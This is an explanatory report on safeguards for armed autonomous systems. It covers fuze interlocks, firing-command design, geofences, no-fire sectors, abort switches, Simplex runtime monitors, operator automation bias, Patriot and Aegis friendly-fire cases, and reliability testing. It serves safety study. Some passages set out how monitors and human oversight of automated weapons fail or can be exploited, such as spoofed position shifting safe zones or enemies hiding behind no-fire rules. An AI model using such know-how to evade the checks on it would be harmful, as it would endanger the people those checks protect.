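Requiring both channels to agree before firing suits the patrol robot, while letting either channel trigger fire suits a ship that must not miss an attack. Requiring two out of three channels to agree makes both wrongful firing and missed attacks less likely than with a single channel, but the designers must pay for three channels. The advantage disappears if all the channels make the same mistake. For example, three copies of the 2003 Patriot software would probably all have mistaken the diving Tornado jet for a missile.

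Designers can also choose the wrong safe state. The Pentagon's guide describes an uncrewed boat that went into its preset safe state after a steering cable snapped, and then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have stopped it sooner.

### Interlocks and fire commands

The oldest arming interlocks are in fuzes, the devices that set off a shell or warhead. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads tended to go off by accident. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent physical signs of a launch. A shell's fuze might arm only after both the shock of firing and the spin from the barrel, because a shell that falls off a truck won't be subjected to both.

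The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the American fuze standard, limits how often these protections may fail. It allows one failure in a million fuzes before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence, and one in 10,000 before a shell leaves the tube.

Such interlocks protect the people near the launcher. They don't protect a friendly pilot targeted by mistake, because a missile flying normally towards the wrong aircraft meets every condition for arming. Each added condition can also fail during a proper shot and leave a dud, which the army's own infantry may later walk over.

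The Department of Defense's guide calls for separate "arm" and "fire" messages, each the result of a distinct action by the controller. The weapon should respond only if they arrive in the right order. Each message should also carry the identifier of one weapon, so that neighbouring machines don't act on it. Combined with a code that authenticates the sender, these measures guard against accidental keystrokes, forged orders and orders that reach the wrong machine.

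A rule requiring a second deliberate action before firing might have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, when a single order to ready the launchers was enough to fire a Patriot missile. The crew would have had another chance to notice the mistake, but they would also have lost the speed that was the reason for using automatic mode.

Two messages are also easier to block than one. If each gets through 95% of the time, both arrive only about 90% of the time. Authentication checks who sent an order, not whether the order is right, so it accepts commands from a mistaken operator or from an intruder who has taken over the control station.

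### Limits on time, place and direction

Permission to attack becomes riskier with age, because friendly troops may move towards the target. The guide recommends that each permission expire after a time that suits the mission. One way to set the limit is to work out how soon friends could come within range of the explosion:

time limit = (distance from friends to target − danger radius) / friends' speed.

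If the nearest friendly troops are on foot 500 metres from the target, move at 2 metres a second and must stay 100 metres from the blast, permission to strike should last no more than 200 seconds. If they are in vehicles moving at 10 metres a second, it should last no more than 40 seconds, which is too short for a drone that needs a minute to reach the target. If permission runs out on the way, the drone is still flying with a live warhead but has no target.

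An area limit keeps a weapon from attacking outside a set zone, for instance after it has drifted off course. But the weapon locates the zone using its own estimate of its position. If a false satellite signal shifts this estimate by a kilometre, the zone shifts by the same distance, possibly onto friendly troops.

A no-fire sector is a range of directions in which a gun may not shoot. Designers can enforce it with a hard stop, such as a metal block that the barrel can't turn past, or with a soft stop in software. A hard stop works even if the computer fails, but it protects only things that stay in the same place relative to the gun, such as the robot's own antenna. Soldiers move around, so protecting them requires software.

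The width of the sector depends on how far away the friend is and how precisely the robot knows the friend's position. If position error, aiming error and a safety margin add up to 25 metres, the gun must avoid a circle with a 25-metre radius around the friend. The half-angle *θ*, measured from the direction of the friend to each edge of the sector, follows from

sin *θ* = 25 / distance to the friend in metres.

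The half-angle needed to clear the whole circle is about 7 degrees at 200 metres and 30 degrees at 50 metres. Allowing only for sideways error in the friend's estimated position would give about 27 degrees at 50 metres, which is too small because the friend may also be closer to the gun than estimated.

A friendly soldier 50 metres from the robot blocks a 60-degree sector, so six spaced evenly around it at that distance would leave it no direction to fire in. At 200 metres, the same six would block less than a quarter of the circle. Cutting the total error to 12.5 metres would open up about half the circle at 50 metres, so better position data would let the robot fire more often and more safely.

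The no-fire sector must reach as far as the bullets can fly, because a teammate behind the target is also in danger. It protects only the teammates the robot knows about, and if their position reports arrive late, the sector must be widened or it may be in the wrong place. An enemy who works out the rule can approach while keeping a friendly soldier between himself and the gun, so that it won't fire.

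Friendly machines also need protection, and some appear very suddenly. In one of the guide's examples, a defensive weapon fired immediately after an offensive one was launched, and the two collided. The designers should have closed that part of the sky to defensive fire for the few seconds of the launch.

### Stopping an attack that has begun

An abort command can stop an attack if someone notices a mistake after it has started. It needs a working communications link, enough time, and a way to make the weapon safe. A missile that turns away from a friendly jet still has to come down, so its designers must provide an empty area for it to land in or a self-destruct charge. According to the guide, designers should specify exactly which functions an abort stops. An abort that stops only a robot's gun could leave the robot driving towards its own squad, and one that cuts all power could let it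 roll downhill.

The safety of an abort command also depends on who can give it. The guide suggests that several people on a test range may need the power to stop the firing. In combat, the enemy could disarm the whole team by radio if the abort worked without a secret code. But if the abort needs a code, a soldier who sees the gun turning the wrong way may be unable to stop it.

Self-neutralisation is less dangerous to people nearby than self-destruction, because the weapon loses its ability to explode instead of blowing up. The Department of Defense's fuze standard requires electrically fired fuzes to drain their firing energy within 30 minutes after their arming life ends or the fuze fails. This protects troops who cross the area later, but those who arrive within the 30 minutes may still find a live weapon. Even after that, the explosive remains, and nobody can tell by looking that the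 fuze no longer works.

A physical cut-off breaks the firing circuit or removes power from the gun without relying on software. The guide recommends isolating the power until the operator means to fire, so that an electrical short can't launch a weapon. But if a splinter cuts the switch's wiring in an ambush, the weapon may be unable to fire. A cut-off also can't stop a weapon that has received its firing signal but is still in the launcher, where it may go off late. If the switch is on the robot, a soldier must walk up to a malfunctioning gun to use it. A remote switch needs a radio link, as any other remote command does.

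### Safeguards that fail together

Several safeguards protect a team better than one, but the gain is often much smaller than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If two interlocks each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a power surge or a bad software update, that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

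(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000. The pair is about 100 times less reliable than the first calculation implied, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

A third interlock of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, cutting double failures to about one in 90,000. Designers do this by giving the interlocks separate power supplies and wiring and having them sense different things. Speed and acceleration are not different enough, because a device can calculate one from the other.

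The guide also recommends storing safety data in two areas of memory and comparing the copies before use. This detects a damaged memory chip, but it doesn't detect wrong coordinates typed in by an operator, because both copies will contain the same error.

The weak point of such calculations is the shared fraction. Double failures are so rare that engineers seldom have enough data to measure it, and the tenth used here is only an illustration. A shared cause can also be hard to spot in advance, as the missing data link was in the Tornado accident.

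### A simple program that watches a complex one

The safeguards so far mostly allow or block one action, while a runtime monitor checks everything a controller does. The monitor is a simple program that overrides a complex one before it crosses a safety limit. The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The complex controller might be a neural network that drives a robot well but that nobody can fully verify. The backup is much simpler and might only be able to brake. A switch selects many times a second which controller's command reaches the wheels.

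*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switch as a short rule. The monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would put the machine in one time step later. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it passes the backup's command through.

The safe set must leave out every state from which the backup could no longer prevent an accident, even if nothing is wrong yet. A robot moving at 10 metres a second needs 12.5 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 4 metres a second every second (10² / (2 × 4)). If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another metre between checks, so the backup must take over at least 13.5 metres before the limit.

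With this design, engineers have to verify only the backup, the monitor and the switch, which are small enough to analyse thoroughly. The guide recommends running such safety functions separately from the complex software. In its example, a ground vehicle runs its stability checks on a separate processor, so a fault in the navigation software can't corrupt them.

A control barrier function is a less abrupt alternative. Let *h* be the remaining safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest friend minus 25 metres. The robot is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. The barrier condition is

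d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. In words, the margin may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per second. With *α* = 0.4, a robot with 20 metres of margin may approach the friend at up to 8 metres a second, and one with 5 metres of margin at up to 2. At zero margin it may not approach at all, and if the friend walks towards it, it has to back away.

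If the robot always moves as fast as the rule allows, the margin shrinks as *h*₀e^(−*αt*), where *h*₀ is the margin at the start, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. The guarantee holds only if the robot can slow down as quickly as the rule requires. Near a friend who is standing still, a robot with a top speed of 10 metres a second and the brakes described above can do this for values of *α* up to 0.4.

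*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the main approaches. Barrier functions can make the controls flip rapidly back and forth, and the machine must keep solving an optimisation problem as it moves. Another approach gradually blends the two controllers' commands, which makes the result hard to verify. A third calculates every state the machine could reach, which takes a lot of computing and tends to produce overly wide estimates. The paper favours Simplex for machines with little computing power and little time. It also proposes a new version of Simplex, so its comparison isn't neutral, but the drawbacks it lists are real.

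American F-16 fighters already use a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which tracks a human pilot's flying instead of a neural network. It predicts the jet's path from its position, its performance and a stored terrain map. According to the U.S. Air Force, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the jet is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the system.

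DefenceTalk reports that US Air Force F-16s had 34 accidents of the kind the system is meant to prevent between 1992 and 2004, in which a jet under control flew into the ground, and that 24 people died. According to the US Air Force, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 development test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who had passed out in a hard turn. The page quotes Tucker Hamilton, who later told the story of the rogue drone, as saying that the system saves lives.

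The exact count is less certain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, perhaps because it is older. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves by a different version on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. Counting a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered anyway. The tallies also leave out any jets that crashed despite having the system. Even so, a dozen saves is strong evidence that a monitor can work in service. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* described the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

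Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a monitor on an armed robot. It can locate the ground from a stored map, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Because it waits until the last moment, it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Soldiers, however, move and don't appear on a stored map, and a robot that brakes to protect one soldier may leave another without cover.

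### Why a monitor cannot check who is hostile

A monitor can enforce a distance or a firing sector because both depend on things that sensors measure directly. *Perception Simplex* (2022) makes this point about self-driving cars. To avoid a collision, a car needs an obstacle's distance, within a known error, and a boundary it must not cross, but it doesn't need to classify the obstacle as a pedestrian or a bin. Engineers can check a laser scanner against a tape measure, find the scanner's largest likely error and add that to the safety margin.

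A sensor cannot measure hostility in this way. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that a monitor checking a neural network's perception has no correct answer to compare it with while the system is running, so it can only look for indirect signs of error. It might compare the network's output with another sensor's data, the laws of physics or the network's own output a moment earlier, or look for unusual activity inside the network.

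These checks would catch an object that is labelled a tank but moves at 300 kilometres an hour, or that is labelled a tree in the next frame, but they would miss an allied T-72 that the network has labelled an enemy T-72. The laser scanner would confirm a solid object of the right size, its speed would be plausible, and the label would stay the same from one frame to the next. If the monitor uses the same camera as the network, a false picture from that camera will cause the same error in both, which is another common-cause failure.

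According to *Safe Perception* (2022), a perception monitor that rarely misses an error tends to raise many false alarms, and on a weapon each false alarm could block a shot that the team needs. To certify such a monitor, engineers would also have to know how perception errors affect the safety of the whole system, which *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls an unsolved problem.

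Designers can partly avoid this problem by giving the monitor a rule that doesn't depend on allegiance. For example, the monitor could stop an anti-drone gun from firing whenever any person, friend or enemy, is in the line of fire. That would work well for air defence but would make the gun useless against attacking infantry.

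## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

A runtime monitor can't distinguish an allied tank from an enemy one, so armed forces usually leave that judgement to a person. That person can act as a failsafe only if they have enough time to decide, information the machine lacks, a working way to intervene, and the willingness to disagree with the machine. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold at once only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

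The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and almost no information from outside the battery. An operator who studies the same blurred image as the classifier may have plenty of time but no other information to check the classification against.

After the Patriot accidents, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) told the US Army in *The Human Side of Automation* that supervising is also a different job from operating. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which may not form a coherent job. To step in usefully, supervisors have to notice what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next, which is hard if they have had little part in the work until something goes wrong. When little happens on a display, even highly motivated people struggle to watch it for more than about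 half an hour. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking.

### The time budget

Giving a supervisor too much work is as bad as giving them too little. Suppose one person oversees 20 drones, and each drone proposes an attack every five minutes on average. The supervisor then receives a proposal every 15 seconds on average (300 seconds / 20 drones), and in that time must look at the picture, check where friendly troops are and decide whether to approve the attack.

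Engineers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = average time between one machine's requests / time needed for each request.

*FleetScape* (2026) applies this formula to civilian inspection drones. It estimates that each drone needs a person's attention about every 263 seconds, and that each manual takeover lasts about 38 seconds. If every interruption took that long, one person could look after about seven drones. Checking an attack may take longer, for instance if the operator has to radio the nearest unit. If each check took 60 seconds, one person could oversee five of the armed drones instead of 20.

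Military planners are considering much larger teams. *GURU* (2026) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described at least one operator per aircraft as normal for military drones in 2019. One DARPA programme had a single commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, and another considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. If 250 robots proposed attacks at the rate in the example, a lone supervisor would have 1.2 seconds to review each proposal. *GURU* proposes that people set the mission's aims and limits, authorise actions and handle exceptions while the aircraft fly themselves. This saves time on steering but not on authorising attacks, unless one authorisation covers many of them.

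Proposals can also pile up when the operator has enough time on average, because they don't arrive evenly. Several drones may find the same convoy at once, for instance. If the proposals in the example arrive at random and each check takes 12 seconds, the operator is busy 80% of the time. By a standard queueing formula, a proposal then waits an average of 24 seconds before the operator looks at it, and 36 seconds for an answer. A friendly vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 360 metres in those 36 seconds.

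Weapons differ in how they handle the waiting proposals. Hawley and his co-authors describe a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. On one step the computer acts only if the operator approves, and on the next it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. An overloaded operator lets targets escape if the weapon needs approval, but lets attacks go ahead unchecked if it needs a veto to stop. If the drones in the example fire after 20 seconds without a veto and the operator takes proposals in order, about two-thirds of the attacks start before the operator has finished checking them.

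No fixed number of robots per person is safe in general. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Their accuracy changed little when the swarm gained or lost two drones between clips, but fell when it grew by eight or more. Some volunteers felt relieved when the swarm shrank slightly, but they tended to rate their workload at least as high as when its size had not changed. Real swarms also change size, as drones crash or reinforcements arrive. The volunteers only watched, though, and deciding whether to attack is presumably harder.

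### Do people follow bad advice?

Even with enough time, a supervisor may accept the machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 volunteers online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave advice, which was random, though participants didn't know this. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

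When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time and the online volunteers 67%. They reversed their decisions about killing at similar rates, 62% and 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% in their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed, and the online volunteers' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot contradicted participants at random, so it was usually wrong, because their first answers were usually right. It made little difference whether the robot was physically present, looked human or communicated mainly through a text box.

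Changing one's mind was not foolish in itself. Suppose a participant expects to be right 60% of the time and the robot 80%. When they disagree, the robot is right with probability

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

so switching makes sense. The mistake was to believe in the robot's ability without any evidence of it. The online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, even though it had told them it could be wrong and nobody had shown them its results.

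A much larger experiment found less switching. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. Participants then received advice, described as coming from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Overall, they switched 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their main measure counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how readily people defer but not how often deferring caused a mistake.

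### From volunteers to trained crews

Researchers can isolate a cause in experiments like these because they control when the advice is wrong. But the results can't be used to estimate how often an army's own crews would follow bad advice. A trained crew knows its equipment, has procedures and colleagues, and has seen the system make mistakes, but it may also be tired and under attack. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for studies of people with relevant experience.

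Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

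Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is about what guessing would produce. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but West Point also selects its students. And cadets are not yet officers with years of experience on one weapon.

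The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include rounds in which a cadet kept a correct answer that the program had confirmed, which isn't a rejection of its advice.

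Working with a machine for longer doesn't necessarily make people harder to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months doing command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. About half changed their answer when the adviser recommended minimising total deaths (20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human). Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure mistakes, and some cadets might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Even so, commanders who rely on a supervisor's judgement have reason to worry that two short messages could move it back and forth.

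### Patriot and Aegis

How much a crew trusts its machine also depends on the organisation the crew works for. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems with similar abilities, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets, and fire without approval unless someone stops them. The two services taught their crews to use these functions very differently.

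| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode | Three separate functions that crews can switch on in any combination |
| Doctrine | Automatic firing was the default in 2002 guidance | People make the decisions where possible |
| Identifying a track | Crews tended to accept the computer's answer | Several qualified sailors take part, even when the system is in an automatic mode |
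| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warned crews that equipment could fail |

The Patriot crews' training affected how they behaved even in semi-automatic mode, which left the decision to them. A person who approves whatever the computer recommends adds only a short delay. The study quotes a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew "is de facto a fully automated system."

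The Navy's approach had its own weakness. The 1991 manual told crews that a missing IFF reply might mean faulty equipment, and that they should get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," so even crews who had learned to doubt their equipment were told to treat the aircraft as hostile.

Comparing an Army battery with a warship is useful, but it can't separate the effect of training from their other differences. The comparison's evidence on doctrine is also old. Investigators of the 2024 Gettysburg shootdown criticised the ship's Aegis crew for overtrusting its equipment, so a tradition of human decision-making evidently doesn't rule out overtrust.

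### A crew that misread correct data

In the best-known Aegis accident, in 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, during the Iran-Iraq war, killing nearly 300 people. According to the 2024 study, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew mistakenly reported a military aircraft that was descending, which looked like an attack.

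The crew was under great stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier. Someone who expects an attack may see one in a track that doesn't show one. The ship already had the correct data, so more accurate sensors would not have helped.

It is less clear whether the crew distrusted the computer or never took in what it showed. The 2026 West Point paper says that the crew rejected the system's output, which would suggest distrust. The 2024 study, which shares an author with that paper, says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. A crew that rejects good data needs to understand better when to trust the system, whereas a crew that overlooks it needs a clearer display, fewer competing tasks or a colleague who reads the altitude aloud. An operator under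 fire on a human-robot team could make the same mistake, misreading a correctly marked friendly vehicle as an attacker and killing friendly soldiers.

### Safeguards before the trigger

People make the same kinds of mistakes when they control every step themselves. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the Navy, studied real operations to see how much protection a human decision to fire provides. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the 2003 fighting in Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties (17%).

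In one of CNA's cases, a company of US Marines crossed a bridge at Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003. A second company, which was in heavy fighting and did not know where the first was, called for air support. The A-10 pilots who responded were wrongly told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. They made at least eight attacks over about 20 minutes, and American fire killed at least 10 Marines. People made every decision, and another human approval based on the same false information would not have prevented the attacks.

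CNA concludes that humans should have control throughout the targeting process, from planning onwards. It lists missed chances to prevent a Patriot missile from killing an F/A-18 pilot in 2003. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A radar plane was reporting the jets as friendly, but the Patriot crew did not match that report to its own track or check with a higher headquarters that might have known more.

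Starting in 2009, the international force in Afghanistan did more of this work before the fighting. Planners looked for places where civilians were at risk, positioned snipers so that troops would need fewer bombs and shells, and studied normal daily life. Civilian casualties from the force's own operations fell, with no apparent harm to its missions or troops. Other things in the war also changed, so it is unclear exactly how much these steps contributed.

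Acting early also leaves fewer mistakes for the supervisor to catch. Suppose a machine proposes 100 mistaken attacks and its supervisor catches 80, so 20 go ahead. If planning halves the number of mistaken proposals, perhaps by keeping friendly units out of the search area, and the supervisor still catches 80%, only 10 go ahead. Without that planning, the supervisor would have to catch 90% to get the same result. However, early safeguards go out of date. At Nasiriyah, for example, the Marines had moved beyond where others thought they were.

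CNA's evidence doesn't show that the final human decision is worthless, because its cases come from operations that went wrong. They leave out those in which a pilot looked again, held fire and caused no casualties. In one of CNA's cases, from 2010, American helicopter crews attacking a convoy in Afghanistan stopped when they saw people in the bright clothing typical of Afghan women. The crews had already caused many of the 23 civilian casualties, but stopping probably prevented more.

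### When operators distrust a sound system

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation, meaning overreliance on it, from disuse, meaning neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped. Both can harm a team. The crew of the Chancellorsville ignored a correct recommendation to fire at the drone that then hit the ship.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attackers and gives a false alarm for one in 100 harmless aircraft. If a crew sees 1,000 harmless aircraft for every attacker, it gets about ten false alarms for each real one. The crew may then stop reacting quickly or turn the alarm off, even though the system still detects almost every attack. In simulated flights, pilots reacted more slowly to missile warnings as false alarms became more common, and more missiles hit their aircraft.

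Distrust can be reasonable, and a crew should switch off a gun that sometimes aims at friendly soldiers, even if it is right most of the time. But crews judge a system by the errors they see, and they notice false alarms much more easily than attacks the system prevented. A commander can also overreact on behalf of every crew, as the Air Force arguably did in 2003 when it barred Patriot units from firing without its approval.

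### Do the remedies work?

The evidence for training, which comes from the West Point comparison, is the most encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the cadets' education helped or which part did. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI deferred to it more than people with almost none, which suggests that a short introduction could even make people defer more. However, the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

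Crews also need to practise the task without the machine, because skills fade. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted its speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Investigators were concerned that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions.

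A supervisor is more likely to miss a machine's mistakes when the machine is usually right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a program that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If one attack proposal in 1,000 is wrong and a proposal arrives every 15 seconds, an operator sees a mistake about once every four hours, and by then approving has become a habit. Exercises could include many more machine errors than crews would see in combat, though too many might teach crews to distrust a reliable system.

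Changes to the interface have mixed results. A 2025 review that the West Point paper cites found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or too demanding to follow, can increase misplaced trust. Adding warnings can also fail. The cockpit of Flight 447 produced so many alerts that the crew struggled to work out what was happening.

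Showing people how uncertain a machine is may help if they know how to use the information. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The comparable civilians switched about equally often in both cases. These descriptions were of the adviser in general, but an operator needs to know how doubtful a particular target is. A displayed probability also has to be accurate, and the Air Force target-recognition program was overconfident. A general disclaimer appears to do little, judging by Holbrook's robot, which said that it could be wrong.

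The remaining remedy is to make people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this, citing an experiment in which similar methods reduced overtrust, but that experiment was about planning healthy meals. Their own results are discouraging, because participants committed to an answer before hearing from the robot and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

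A stricter rule would let the weapon fire only if the person and the machine each judged the target hostile, and the person could not change their first answer afterwards. Suppose the machine mistakes 2% of friendly vehicles for targets and the person mistakes 10%. If their errors are independent, both will mistake only 0.2% of friendly vehicles, whereas a person who copies the machine leaves the rate at 2%. The stricter rule would also miss more enemies. If the machine recognises 95% of hostile vehicles and the person 90%, both will recognise only about 86%. The operator also has to examine each scene without the machine's help, and if that doubles the time for a check from 15 seconds to 30, one person can oversee 10 drones instead of 20.

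## How much reliability can testing show?

A claim that a classifier mistakes only 2% of friendly vehicles for targets deserves little trust until someone has measured the error rate. Measuring such a rare error takes a surprisingly large number of trials.

Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so

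95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure let testers be 95% confident that the weapon fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. If every trial used up a million-dollar missile, 30,000 trials would cost $30 billion. A single success, such as the MQ-28's shot at Woomera, rules out only failure rates above 95% with the same confidence.

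Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't very reassuring in a large war. Over 50,000 engagements, the expected number of failures is five (50,000 × 0.0001), and the chance of having none is below 1%. To bring the expected number down to 0.1, the army would need a failure rate of 1 in 500,000, and showing that would take 1.5 million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes independent trials, which are hard to arrange. The US Air Force's automatic ground-avoidance system made 1,670 pull-ups in testing without a failure. If all the pull-ups were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 560. But they took place on only 103 flights, and pull-ups on the same flight share an aircraft and weather. Counting each flight as one trial gives a bound of about 1 in 34. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

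Statisticians can correct for this if they know how similar the trials in a group are. With *m* trials in each group and a correlation of *ρ* between them,

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose testers show a classifier 30,000 pictures of friendly vehicles, 100 from each of 300 scenes, and the correlation between results from the same scene is 0.1. The pictures then provide only about as much information as 2,750 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 900 instead of the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent trials would give.

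### When old evidence stops counting

A test measures the reliability of one version of a weapon under particular conditions. Suppose 30,000 clean trials have put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and then the manufacturer updates the software. Its engineers think there is a 1% chance that the update contains a fault that makes one engagement in 100 fail. That possibility adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected failure rate (0.01 × 0.01), which equals the upper bound from the earlier trials. The engineers can rerun the old tests, but the new fault may appear only in conditions those tests never covered. If updates come every month, running 30,000 new trials for each would require about 1,000 trials a day.

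A manufacturer's long flight record may reveal little about the reliability of its new software. General Atomics, whose drones have flown more than 9 million hours, builds the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed escort for fighter pilots that first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after takeoff in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The millions of hours flown by the company's other drones therefore had not tested it.

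Moving a weapon to a new theatre can have the same effect even if its code does not change, as the Army found when it deployed Patriot among many friendly aircraft. A new enemy tactic is worse, because the enemy is looking for conditions in which the weapon fails. If an enemy uses a false signal in a tenth of engagements, and the signal makes the weapon attack friendly vehicles half the time, the weapon will fail in at least 5% of engagements, whatever its failure rate in earlier tests. The Department of Defense therefore requires a new review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

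### How armed forces test

Simulation is the only practical way to run tens of thousands of engagements, and it is good at finding dangerous combinations of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, jamming or a dead transponder, produce more than a million combinations, which a computer can test in about 12 days at one per second. But a simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. If 1% of real engagements involve something they left out, and the weapon makes a mistake in 5% of those, the real failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, even if every simulated run was clean.

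Range trials use real hardware, so they can reveal faults in engines, wiring and release mechanisms that a simulator leaves out. But few trials are run, and a fault that appears once in 1,000 shots has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten shots.

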